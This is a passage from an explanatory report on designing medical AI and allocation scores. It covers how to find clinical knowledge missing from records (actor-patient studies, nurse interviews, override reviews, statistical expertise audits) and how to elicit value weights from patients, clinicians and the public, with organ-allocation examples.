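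The main argument for rubrics, as for any written objective, is that people can read them and object. A patient group could notice that the fever rubric gives only five points for asking the baby's age, and demand more. But reading the criteria is not enough, because the problem in the fever example appears only when someone adds up the points. Publishing the rubric together with tests like the edited answers would let outsiders see what it rewards in practice.

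Publishing the physicians' votes would help too, since readers could see which criteria nearly everyone supported and which split the panel. HealthBench's existing votes can't show this for individual cases, because 94% of the cases had only two graders. When those two disagreed, nobody can tell whether one held an unusual view or the profession is evenly divided.

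## Finding what clinicians know that the data do not hold

People who write a reward or a rubric can include only what they think of, so someone should look for what they missed before the system is used. Clinicians are the obvious people to ask, though they also overlook things and are wrong about some of what they think they know.

### Actors in the waiting room

Between 2007 and 2009, Saul Weiner, a physician at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and his colleagues sent actors posing as patients to 111 doctors. The doctors had agreed to take part but did not know which patients were actors. Each of the four scripts contained two hints, one medical and one about the patient's life. Medical Xpress' *Physicians perform poorly when patients need special care* (2010) describes one script, in which a 42-year-old man with worsening asthma mentions that he coughs at night and has lost his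 job. The cough suggests acid reflux, and the lost job suggests he no longer has health insurance.

If the doctor asked about a hint, the actor's answer depended on which version of the case the researchers had randomly assigned. In one version, neither hint revealed a problem and the usual treatment was right. In the others, the doctor had to change the plan because of the reflux, the insurance or both.

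| What complicated the case | Visits with error-free care |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% |
| A medical problem | 38% |
| The patient's circumstances | 22% |
| Both | 9% |

Weiner calls it a *contextual error* when a doctor overlooks circumstances that should change the treatment. Doctors asked follow-up questions for 51% of the hints about patients' lives and 63% of the medical hints. Lack of time doesn't seem to explain the errors, since doctors who spotted and dealt with the patient's circumstances took no longer on average than those who didn't. The percentages are not error rates for ordinary practice, because the study used only four scripts and every visit included an opportunity for error.

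These errors also affect any software trained on medical records. If the doctor never asks about the job, the record won't mention the insurance. *A qualitative evaluation of the crucial attributes of contextual Information* notes that clinicians often don't assess how well patients manage in daily life, and often don't record it when they do. Records can also contain things that never happened. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* cites research in which actors posed as patients and found that clinicians had not performed nearly a third of the physical examination steps they recorded.

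### Interviews about difficult cases

If Polanyi was right that skilled people can't fully state what they know, asking clinicians in general terms how they make decisions may not reveal much. In the *critical decision method*, they instead go back through one real case in detail. This was the most common way of drawing out experts' knowledge in the research covered by *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, where 36 studies used it.

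Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used it to study how nurses recognise necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease of very small babies that kills 20% to 40% of those who get it. Its early signs are easy to mistake for an immature digestive system. The researchers interviewed 19 intensive care nurses for up to two hours each:

1. The nurse described a time when she suspected the disease and was right.
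2. Together they drew a timeline of what happened.
3. The interviewer went back along the timeline and asked what the nurse had noticed and thought at each point.
4. The nurse then described a case in which her suspicion was wrong, and one in which she missed the disease or thought it was something else.
5. The researchers divided the transcripts wherever a nurse's view of the situation had changed, which gave 117 segments, and recorded the signs she had noticed and how worried she was.

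Nursing textbooks focused on the abdomen and often listed early and late signs together. The nurses also watched the baby's colour, activity and breathing, and what they called the look of the baby. One or two early signs, such as a swelling belly, made them watch more closely. If they also saw signs of infection, they usually told a doctor or senior nurse. A developer could turn most of this into data, for instance by recording the baby's girth at every check. The look of the baby is harder to measure, although a nurse could rate it.

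Asking about wrong suspicions and missed cases helps because people may otherwise recall only their successes. The study did not test whether the signs predicted the disease. The most experienced nurses described largely the same strategies as those with one to three years in intensive care. Militello suggests that two years of nursing may be enough to learn these strategies, but nurses would also agree if they had all picked up the same mistaken belief.

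Interviews can also reveal what is wrong with a target. For *On paper it was a surgical success*, Modderkolk, Schoon and colleagues (2026) asked 18 Dutch hospital specialists for cases in which they had taken a patient's circumstances into account and cases in which they had failed to. One case involved a man in his seventies who survived aortic surgery and six weeks in intensive care. His doctors had not looked into an earlier psychiatric admission, and six months later he was in a psychiatric hospital. If a model's target were survival, his operation would count as a success.

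The researchers compared the cases with a standard list of 12 kinds of circumstance, such as money and social support, and had to add two more, sexuality and the meaning of the illness in the patient's life. One man, for example, had refused a catheter so that he could still have sex with his wife. A questionnaire based on the standard list could easily have missed his reason.

The specialists described 25 cases in which they had used such knowledge and only nine in which they had overlooked it. Modderkolk and colleagues think they described fewer oversights partly because missed circumstances are hard to recognise even in hindsight, which is a good reason to interview patients and relatives as well.

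### Listening to consultations

Observation can reveal what clinicians don't know they missed. In a 2013 study by Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes*, 774 real patients at two American veterans' clinics carried hidden audio recorders into appointments with trainee doctors, who had consented in advance.

One researcher searched each patient's record for warning signs, such as missed appointments or diabetes that had got out of control. Two others, working separately, each wrote down a question the doctor should ask about the warning sign and listened to the recording for anything close to it. If the patient revealed a relevant circumstance, such as a move to night shifts that made it hard to take pills on time, they wrote down a suitable response and checked whether the doctor's plan resembled it. Someone who did not know how the doctor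 had done followed the patient's record for up to nine months to see whether the original problem improved.

Doctors asked about only 32% of the 548 warning signs. The recordings revealed a relevant circumstance behind 208 of them, sometimes because the patient brought it up, and doctors adapted the plan to 59% of these circumstances. When they did, the problem later improved in 71% of cases, compared with 46% when they didn't. Doctors who listen well may be better in other ways, so the difference may not be entirely due to the adapted plans. The standard for improvement was also low, since any fall in blood pressure counted.

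Doctors asked about 47% of lapses in taking medicines, but only 17% of missed appointments and 9% of missed tests. The record includes all of these lapses, but usually not the reasons for them. A model can learn that patients who miss appointments tend to do badly without being able to distinguish a man who works nights from one who is losing his memory, though the two need different help. Counting the reasons that come up in recordings would show developers which ones are common enough to deserve their own field in the record.

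### Reading the overrides

Hospitals that already use alerts can also learn from *overrides*, cases where clinicians decided against the software's recommendation. Each could point to something the software doesn't take into account, but the reasons clinicians give are often uninformative. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Their most common reasons were that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, which didn't explain what was wrong with the advice. The 98 typed comments were more useful, and some explained that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug.

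Few clinicians type comments if they can avoid it. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of the overrides and typed something for less than 0.5%, and 68% of what they typed was gibberish such as "CCCC".

A useful review therefore starts with a sample of overrides small enough for someone to read the patients' notes and question the clinicians while they still remember the case. The reviewer then sorts them by cause, because each cause needs a different response:

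- *The alert is faulty.* *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that appears if a doctor starts checking a patient's medicines before the pharmacist has finished. Overriding it reveals nothing about the patient.
- *The software ignores something in the record.* According to the review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, clinicians often override drug warnings because the patient has taken the drug before without trouble. Software could often check that for itself.
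- *The clinician knows something that nobody recorded.* These are the cases the reviewer is looking for.
- *The clinician is wrong.* In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides of drug-interaction warnings inappropriate because, for example, the combination could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure.

Clinicians sometimes work around software in ways that its log does not show. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, analysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. One clinician said that for an unusually fit 80-year-old they would enter an age of 70, to see how a fitter patient might respond to treatment. This suggests that the software needs a measure of fitness, but its records would show only that the patient was 70.

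The clinicians wanted AI systems to reduce their uncertainty or tell them something new that they could act on, while the AI experts gave priority to performance scores. Software that reaches the same conclusion as a doctor from the same facts could score very well but be of little use to her. Sixteen people are too few to show how common these views are, but developers who decide without clinicians what a system lacks may look only for what would raise its score.

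### Learning from when nurses check

Software can sometimes detect a clinician's unspoken worry. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes CONCERN, a system that calculates a patient's risk every hour, partly from when and how often nurses assess the patient. Nurses tend to check more often on patients they are uneasy about, even if they can't say why.

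In a randomised trial covering 60,893 hospital stays, patients whose care teams saw the CONCERN score had a 35.6% lower risk of dying in hospital at any given time, according to Liu's summary on the medical site JournalFeed. Epic's first sepsis model also detected clinicians' suspicions, through their antibiotic orders, but was of little use to doctors who already had those suspicions. CONCERN can help because it alerts the rest of the team to a nurse's worry. But it depends on nurses choosing when to check on patients, so a hospital that scheduled all checks at fixed times could lose much of the signal.

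### A test for hidden expertise

Of these methods, only the CONCERN trial shows whether what clinicians notice is worth knowing. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a statistical test that pairs patients who look the same in the data and checks whether the clinician's decisions still predict which of them will do badly.

Suppose a hospital finds 100 such pairs. In 60 of them, the doctor admitted both patients or sent both home, so her decisions can't show whether she could tell them apart. In another 32, she admitted only one, but both patients had the same outcome. In the remaining eight, she admitted only one patient and only one did badly, and in seven of these she had admitted the right one.

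If she knew nothing beyond the data, she would have an even chance of getting each of the eight pairs right. The chance of getting at least seven right would be 9 in 256, or 3.5%, so she probably knew something the data did not hold. In practice, a computer randomly swaps the decisions within pairs many times and counts how often the shuffled decisions do at least as well as the real ones.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as a mistake if the patient died or came back to hospital within that time.

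| Who goes into hospital | Share admitted | Bad outcomes caught | Decisions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctors chose | 86% | 99% | 55% |
| Anyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 98% | 60% |
| Anyone scoring above 2 | 73% | 97% | 66% |
| Anyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 73% | 79% |

The score made fewer mistakes overall, but the doctors knew something that was not in it. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts, there were 44 in which the doctors admitted only one patient and only one did badly. In 42 of those pairs, the doctors had correctly admitted the patient who did badly. The chance of doing that well by guessing is less than one in ten billion.

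This does not show how much the doctors knew, because 44 pairs out of 1,000 is not many. It also doesn't show that their knowledge was missing from the medical record. The score ignores blood thinners, for example, which some records include. Repeating the test with blood thinners as a tenth fact would show how much was left to explain. But each added fact makes matching patients harder to find, and the researchers acknowledge that their test is not suited to large numbers of facts. Reading the notes for the 44 pairs, including the two the doctors got wrong, could also give interviewers good cases to ask about.

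The test can mislead if doctors' decisions change outcomes. If being in hospital makes an urgent procedure more likely, doctors will seem to have foreseen a procedure that they helped to cause. In this study a different specialist usually decided whether to do the procedure, which reduces the problem.

### The broken leg

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl described the best argument for overriding a formula. A formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

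Meehl nevertheless believed that formulas usually predict better than experts, and later evidence supported him. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, although one would expect to hear about a broken leg in an interview. Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in 1989 that experts who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions.

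Some arithmetic shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a formula answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 80 out of 100 patients, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and a doctor overrides it for ten patients. The overrides help only if the formula was wrong for more than five of those ten. If she had picked them at random, we would expect it to be wrong for only two. So she has to find patients for whom the formula is much less reliable than usual, not just patients she knows something interesting about.

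In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) looked for mistakes of this kind in 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital. They trained a model to predict which patients would test positive for a blocked heart artery, then compared its predictions with doctors' decisions about whom to test. Doctors tested many patients who had little to gain from it. The researchers estimated that 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 for each year of life they saved.

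Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested. They might have had good reasons that were not in the data, such as how the patient looked or the result of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The researchers therefore looked at the next 30 days, during which these patients had heart attacks and other serious heart problems at rates well above the level at which guidelines recommend testing. Many had not had an ECG, which suggests that their doctors had not considered a heart problem.

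The researchers then compared shifts, because some teams order more tests than others and patients don't choose which team is on duty. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were 32% less likely to die in the following year. Doctors seemed to rely on too few facts and give too much weight to obvious ones such as chest pain.

Even so, the doctors had useful information that the model lacked. When the researchers added ECGs for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients, including all the untested patients with the highest predicted risk. Some of the doctors' apparent mistakes were therefore probably sound decisions. Together with the bleeding study, this suggests that doctors often know things the data do not include but still make worse predictions overall, because they combine what they know less consistently than a formula does.

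### Telling knowledge from noise

A hospital should test clinicians' hunches by having them record their own risk estimate for each patient before they see the software's score. It can then compare patients with similar scores. If the patients the clinicians worried about did worse, the clinicians had noticed something the score missed. The hospital should check the result in a new group of patients, because anyone who tests enough hunches will find one that fits by chance.

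Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, argue that a clinician's knowledge, even when it is informative, is worth consulting only if it could change what happens to the patient. Suppose that treating a sick patient does five times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, so the threshold for treatment is a risk of 1 in 6, or about 17%. If the software estimates a risk of 30% and the doctor's knowledge raises it to 60%, the patient gets treatment either way and the knowledge adds nothing. If it raises the risk from 10% to 40%, the patient gets treatment she would otherwise have missed. The expected gain is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1, or 1.4 times the harm of treating a healthy patient.

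Shah and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays, using software and five radiologists who looked for five conditions. With a threshold of 50%, a radiologist tended to improve the decision on the same X-rays where they most improved the prediction. With a threshold of 17%, the link disappeared. With a threshold of 83%, the radiologist's opinion would not have changed any decisions in 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. The experiment used the majority opinion of the other four radiologists as the correct answer, so it can't show how often the changed decisions would have helped patients. But it does show that a hospital that changes its threshold should reconsider which cases need a human reader.

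If a piece of knowledge passes both checks, developers can try to record it. They can add a field for whether a patient takes blood thinners, and they can have nurses rate how worried they are. If something is too rare to justify a field, as a broken leg might be, staff need an easy way to override the software and say why.

These checks work only for knowledge that predicts the recorded outcome. One of the Dutch surgeons treated a fairly young man with cancer who chose an operation and a permanent stoma (an opening in the abdomen for waste), although other treatments might have let him avoid both. His teenage son had died in a car crash only months before, and he wanted to be finished with hospitals so that he could grieve. Knowing this might not improve a prediction of survival, in which case it would count as noise in a statistical test. The surgeon learned that the decision had been right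 for the man when he later sent a thank-you card.

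## Eliciting weights from patients, clinicians and the public

A developer could not learn from hospital records how much the grieving father valued being finished with hospitals. *Elicitation* means using a structured method to find out what people value and how much. Researchers can also infer values from people's past treatment decisions, but the methods below involve asking people directly.

### Six ways of asking

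Two of the older methods produce quality weights, like those invented earlier for chemotherapy and waiting for a liver. In a *standard gamble*, an interviewer asks a patient with constant itching to choose between living with it and an imaginary treatment that will either cure her or kill her at once. The interviewer varies the chance of a cure until she can't decide. If that happens at 80%, a year with the itching gets a weight of 0.8.

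A *time trade-off* involves no risk. The interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the itching, and an answer of six gives a weight of 0.6. The two questions can produce different weights for the same patient. If she hates gambling with her life, she will demand a high chance of a cure, which makes the itching look milder than it does in the time trade-off.

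Both methods value one state of health at a time. In a *discrete choice experiment*, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several ways, such as survival, side effects and travel. A statistical model then finds the weights that best explain their choices. For two options, A and B, the usual model is

*chance of choosing A = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))*

Here e is about 2.718, and V is the option's value, the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by its weight. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) uses an equivalent formula for choices between kidney patients. Suppose each year of life gained has a weight of 0.1 and each year already spent waiting has a weight of 0.2. Patient A would gain 15 years and has waited one, so V(A) is 1.7. Patient B would gain ten years and has waited three, so V(B) is 1.6. The model predicts that 52.5%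 of people would choose A. The ratio of the weights is often more useful than the prediction. In this example, it means that people treat one year of waiting as equal to two years of life gained.

The table adds three more methods.

| Method | What people do | What it yields | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | Choose between a state of health and a gamble on cure or death | A weight for that state, usually from 0 to 1 | The real decision is risky, as with major surgery |
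| Time trade-off | Give up years of life for better health | The same | Long illnesses, where the main question is quality against length of life |
| Discrete choice experiment | Choose between options that differ in several ways | A weight for each attribute | Comparing treatments or services |
| Analytic hierarchy process | Say which of two considerations matters more, and by how much | Weights that add up to 100% | Designing a points score |
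| Choices between patients | Decide which of two people gets treatment | A score for each type of patient | Sharing out something scarce |
| Deliberative panel | Hear evidence, question experts and discuss | Agreed weights or rules, with reasons | Unfamiliar or disputed questions |

A panel costs far more per person than a survey, and confident speakers can dominate it. But its members can ask what a question means before answering, and they can reject the question.

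### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose a panel designing a score for a scarce treatment decides that urgency matters twice as much as survival and four times as much as waiting time. The three weights are then in the ratio 4:2:1, and dividing each number by seven makes them add up to one.

| | Urgency | Survival | Waiting time | Total with weights 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 | Total with weights 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 |
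|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | **0.66** | 0.56 |
| Patient B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.63 | **0.68** |

Patient A comes first. If the panel had given urgency and survival equal weight, with each still counting twice as much as waiting time, patient B would come first. The order changes when urgency counts 1.75 times as much as survival, and few people could say with confidence whether they would set the ratio above or below that.

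The scales affect the ranking as much as the weights do. If the designers doubled the level of urgency that earns a full mark, the two patients' urgency scores would fall to 0.45 and 0.25. This would have the same effect on the ranking as halving the weight on urgency, so patient B would come first even though the panel had not changed its mind. People who give weights therefore need to know what the top and bottom of each scale mean.

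In the analytic hierarchy process, people compare every pair of criteria, so their answers can conflict. The panel's first two answers imply that survival matters twice as much as waiting time. If the members say it matters three times as much when asked directly, a standard averaging method gives weights of 56%, 32% and 12%. Patient A still ranks first, but a large conflict would be a reason to ask the members what they meant.

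### The American lung score

The United States allocates lungs using weights based partly on such an exercise. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national matching system, used to rank patients by a score that counted the risk of dying on the waiting list twice as much as survival after a transplant. But the rules also set hard boundaries, so a patient inside a circle around the donor's hospital could come before a sicker one just outside it. According to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, the OPTN's board approved a plan in 2018 to replace such boundaries with a single points score, an approach known as continuous distribution.

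*Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports how the OPTN asked people to weight the considerations used in lung allocation. In 2020, 196 people completed an online analytic hierarchy process, in which they compared six considerations in pairs on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). They spent eight minutes on average. Of these participants, 44% worked in transplant hospitals, and 31% were patients or their relatives. The OPTN's lung committee of specialists and community representatives did the same exercise. Researchers also estimated the weights implied by the old rules by analysing past rankings of patients. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* argues that such estimates are mainly useful for comparison with the weights people think a policy should have.

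| Consideration | Old rules | Participants | Committee | Score from 2023 | Score from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying on the waiting list | 7% | 18% | 27% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after a transplant | 3% | 19% | 10% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Age (under 18 or not) | 4% | 22% | 26% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Being hard to match biologically | 5% | 18% | 19% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Having donated an organ | none | 11% | 9% | 5% | 4.7% |
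| Distance from the donor's hospital | 81% | 10% | 9% | 10% | 15% |

The participants' column weights six groups equally, including patients and hospital staff. Alcorn's table lists the committee's weight for biology as 10%, but the committee's other figures imply 19%.

The 81% for proximity under the old rules shows how the range of a scale affects its weight. It comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, and hardly any lung would travel that far. Over shorter distances, proximity still had more influence than any other factor, but far less than 81%.

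All the groups surveyed gave survival more weight, relative to urgency, than the old score did. Hospital staff split the two 44% to 56%, and the general public split them 64% to 36%. The OPTN's final score gives them equal weight, but gives survival more points than either the participants or the committee had suggested. A meeting summary from OPTN (2020) describes how staff taught the committee to think in exchange rates, meaning how much of one consideration makes up for a given amount of another.

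The committee also used simulations. According to its chair's slides in the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021), a weight of 10% for distance and travel gave the least variation in transplant rates between regions. Deaths rose as the weight increased, and rose faster above 10%.

The new score came into use in March 2023. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reviews early studies, which found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The simulations had predicted changes in this direction. But, as with the British liver scheme, the old boundaries disappeared at the same time, which could explain part of the improvement.

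### A five-point change

In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, found that lungs were increasingly going to patients out of order, and that the increase coincided with the new score. Nobody had been asked to weigh this problem. The next month, the OPTN's board voted to raise the weight for distance from 10% to 15% and reduce the other weights in proportion. In its *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, HRSA says it expects the change to shorten journeys and make the rules easier to follow, but not to solve the problem completely.

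Raising the weight on distance by five points changed its trade-off with urgency a lot. A full distance score could make up for 40% of the urgency scale under the 2023 weights (10 ÷ 25) and can make up for 64% under the new ones (15 ÷ 23.6). The board also changed how the score converts miles into points, so the effect on a given patient depends on that as well.

A study covered by RT Magazine modelled the change and found that it would affect nearly 24% of the highest-priority candidates. Patients who are hard to match, such as those with blood type O, would lose more priority than others.

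The board acted under emergency powers, and the change took effect in May 2026, before public comment closed in July (HRSA, 2026). The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient charity, says that the lung committee unanimously opposed the change. The foundation also argued in a letter that out-of-order allocation had largely resolved itself (Lung Transplant Foundation, 2026). A group of New York transplant centres commented on HRSA's website that nobody had published modelling to justify the new weights.

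A board may have good reasons to depart from a survey of 196 people, especially when a problem appears that the survey did not cover. Shorter journeys might mean that more lungs are still usable when they reach patients. But in the earlier simulations, more patients died when distance had a higher weight, so the board needed to show that the benefits would outweigh the additional deaths.

Similar plans for kidneys are on hold. The OPTN ran a kidney weighting exercise in early 2022 with 431 participants, more than twice as many as in the lung exercise (OPTN, 2022). HRSA has since told the OPTN to pause work on continuous distribution until it has dealt with out-of-order allocation (HRSA, *A Year in Review*).

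### Breaking ties in kidney exchange

Some patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate one but is not a match. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors. Software looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets can tie. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other patients have type B and donors with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not both, so one of the two patients with type B will go without.

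Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used the public's views to break such ties. They first asked 100 people, recruited online, to name four facts about patients that ought to affect who gets a kidney and four that ought not to. Age came up most often (80 people said it ought to count and 10 said it ought not to), though the instructions had mentioned it as an example. Health-related behaviour such as drinking came second (53 to 5), general health third (44 to 9) and having dependants fourth (18 to 5).

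The researchers used the top three to describe eight imaginary patients. Another 289 people then saw all 28 possible pairs of these patients and chose who should get the kidney in each.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | How often people chose this patient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One drink a month | None | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
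| 30 | Five drinks a day | None | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | One drink a month | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | None | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, a method for ranking players from the results of their matches:

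*chance of choosing patient 1 over patient 2 = score 1 / (score 1 + score 2)*

For the top two patients this gives 1 ÷ 1.236, or 81%. The scores measure how reliably people prefer one patient to another, and nearly everyone can prefer the same patient even if each person's preference is slight. As Freedman and colleagues point out, the scores therefore don't mean that saving the first patient is four times as important as saving the second.

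For that reason, the software used the scores only to choose between sets of swaps with the same number of transplants. The researchers simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times with the scores and 20 times without. About 62% of patients found a match either way. All eight types of patient had roughly that chance without the scores, but when the scores were used, patients of the highest-scoring type found a match nearly twice as often as those of the lowest-scoring type.

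Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match, where the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs usually found a match whatever their score. Someone who agreed to use the scores as a mild tie-breaker might not expect them to affect one group of patients so much, which is a good reason to simulate a policy before adopting it.

When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, the results were almost identical. This is probably because breaking a tie usually means choosing one patient over another, which depends only on who ranks higher. The exact weights matter more in a points score like the one for lungs, because it adds up different considerations and a small change in the weights can reverse the order of two patients.

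Freedman and colleagues present the study as a demonstration and do not recommend using their scores. A real scheme would need more than two ages, advice on what cancer in remission means for a patient's prospects, and the views of patients, donors and surgeons.

### When people change their answers

A one-off survey can be a poor guide to policy if people would answer differently a week later. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by asking people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with the details in a different order. The 52 people who answered enough questions almost never changed their minds about the three easy pairs. On the three hard pairs, they gave their usual answer 86% to 88% of the time, and only five people were consistent on all six pairs.

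In one hard pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependant. The second would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependants. People chose the first patient 53% of the time. A lead that small is hard to trust when people depart from their own usual answer about 14% of the time.

These inconsistent answers don't seem to come from carelessness. People took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, and they changed their minds more often when their other choices suggested they valued the two patients about equally.

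The researchers also trained a separate model on each session. Two models of the same person, from different sessions, agreed on 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on 73%. By this measure, people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. However, the models are imperfect. Even when the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule, models of the same simulated person from different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs.

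A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found much the same. It followed 404 people through three to five sessions, and they changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Some people relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. Others kept changing which facts they cared about, and models trained on their early answers mostly got worse at predicting later ones.

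People who come to rely on fewer facts may have worked out what matters to them, in which case a developer should use their later answers. Or they may be tired, in which case the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and nobody asked the participants why they changed their minds.

How much these changes of mind matter depends on how the answers are used. Suppose 60% of people really favour patient A, and everyone gives their real preference 86% of the time. A survey would then find 57% in favour of A (0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14). Random changes like these shrink the majority but don't reverse it, so a policy based on thousands of answers can still reflect what most people prefer. When a tool is tuned to one patient, other people's answers can't make up for her changes of mind. And if everyone changes their mind in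 the same direction, for instance after learning how dialysis affects people, surveying more people won't correct the error.

The remedies are fairly easy to apply. Researchers can repeat the hard questions on another day, and show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) notes that people's first few choices can be unstable, so researchers can also begin with practice questions. Boerstler and colleagues think a single survey may be enough when the answer is clear, but that policies on something as serious as who gets a kidney should not rest on studies that did not test whether people's answers change.

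Wording can change answers too. In the lung exercise, people weighed urgency against the chance of surviving at least one year after a transplant. One participant said their answer would differ for longer-term outcomes, and another said one year was not long enough. The final score uses expected survival over five years, so participants weighed a different quantity from the one now in the score. Researchers can test for such effects by randomly assigning people different versions of a question. Freedman and colleagues did this with the position of the two patients on the screen.

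### Values that don't fit a weight

Most scoring systems multiply each fact by a fixed weight and add up the results. To find out whether people think this way, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans while they chose between kidney patients (*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, 2025).

Half of the participants treated at least one fact in a way that a fixed weight can't represent. One cared whether a patient had children but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether there is one child or two. With a fixed weight, a second child adds as many points as the first. Two others thought that dependants mattered only if they were young, or if the patient was. Several ignored small differences, so two extra years on the waiting list might not affect their choice, while five could decide it.

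Many participants said that weighting each fact was close to how they decided, but they could only say which weights were larger. Four changed their opinions as they talked. One first called working hours irrelevant, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

Designers can deal with some of this by using a score that gives points for having any dependants, rather than for each one, and ignores differences below a set size. But someone has to ask people for their reasons first, because if a survey records only their choices, the analysis will fit a fixed weight to all of them.

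Some values are better expressed as rules than as weights. Almost all the participants said, without prompting, that race, gender and religion should not affect a patient's priority, so giving race even a small weight would misrepresent their view. Some also wanted to give lower priority to people who had behaved irresponsibly, regardless of the likely results of a transplant. Researchers can use a survey to estimate a weight for that view, but a health service would still have to decide whether to act on it.

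Other values are left off the list of attributes. In Youssef, Nichol and colleagues' *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials* (2024), an investigator testing AI for eye disease pointed out that patients care about spiritual and religious matters, which health research leaves out. The listed values may also overlap, even though a survey treats them as separate. Maris, Koçar and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, asked 24 heart patients to sort labels such as "transparency" and "human oversight" by importance. When the patients explained their choices, they didn't keep the labels distinct. Some saw the presence of a human as a kind of transparency, so giving the two labels separate weights could count the same concern twice.

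It helps to start with open questions, as Freedman and colleagues did, and to let patients add to the list. Maris and colleagues included a label with a question mark for anything the patients thought was missing. Neither method solves the measurement problem that British liver patients encountered when they asked for quality of life to count.

### Whose answers, and how to combine them

The lung exercise shows how much the choice of participants can matter. Hospital staff were the only group to rank urgency first. Staff at organisations that recover donated organs ranked priority for past organ donors first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last. Counting everyone equally would have favoured hospital staff, the largest group, so Alcorn also reported an average that weighted each group equally. But this gives a small group as much influence as a large one, and somebody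 has to decide what counts as a group.

Each group also has limitations. Patients know what waiting is like, but those who took part were mostly transplant recipients and their families, and nobody can survey the people who died waiting. Doctors understand the medical facts, but earlier research cited by Keswani and colleagues found that kidney specialists would rather leave social considerations to policymakers. Members of the public may need the treatment one day, but eight minutes online gives them little time to think. It seems sensible to ask doctors for the facts and the likely effects of each rule, and to give patients and the public more say over the weights.

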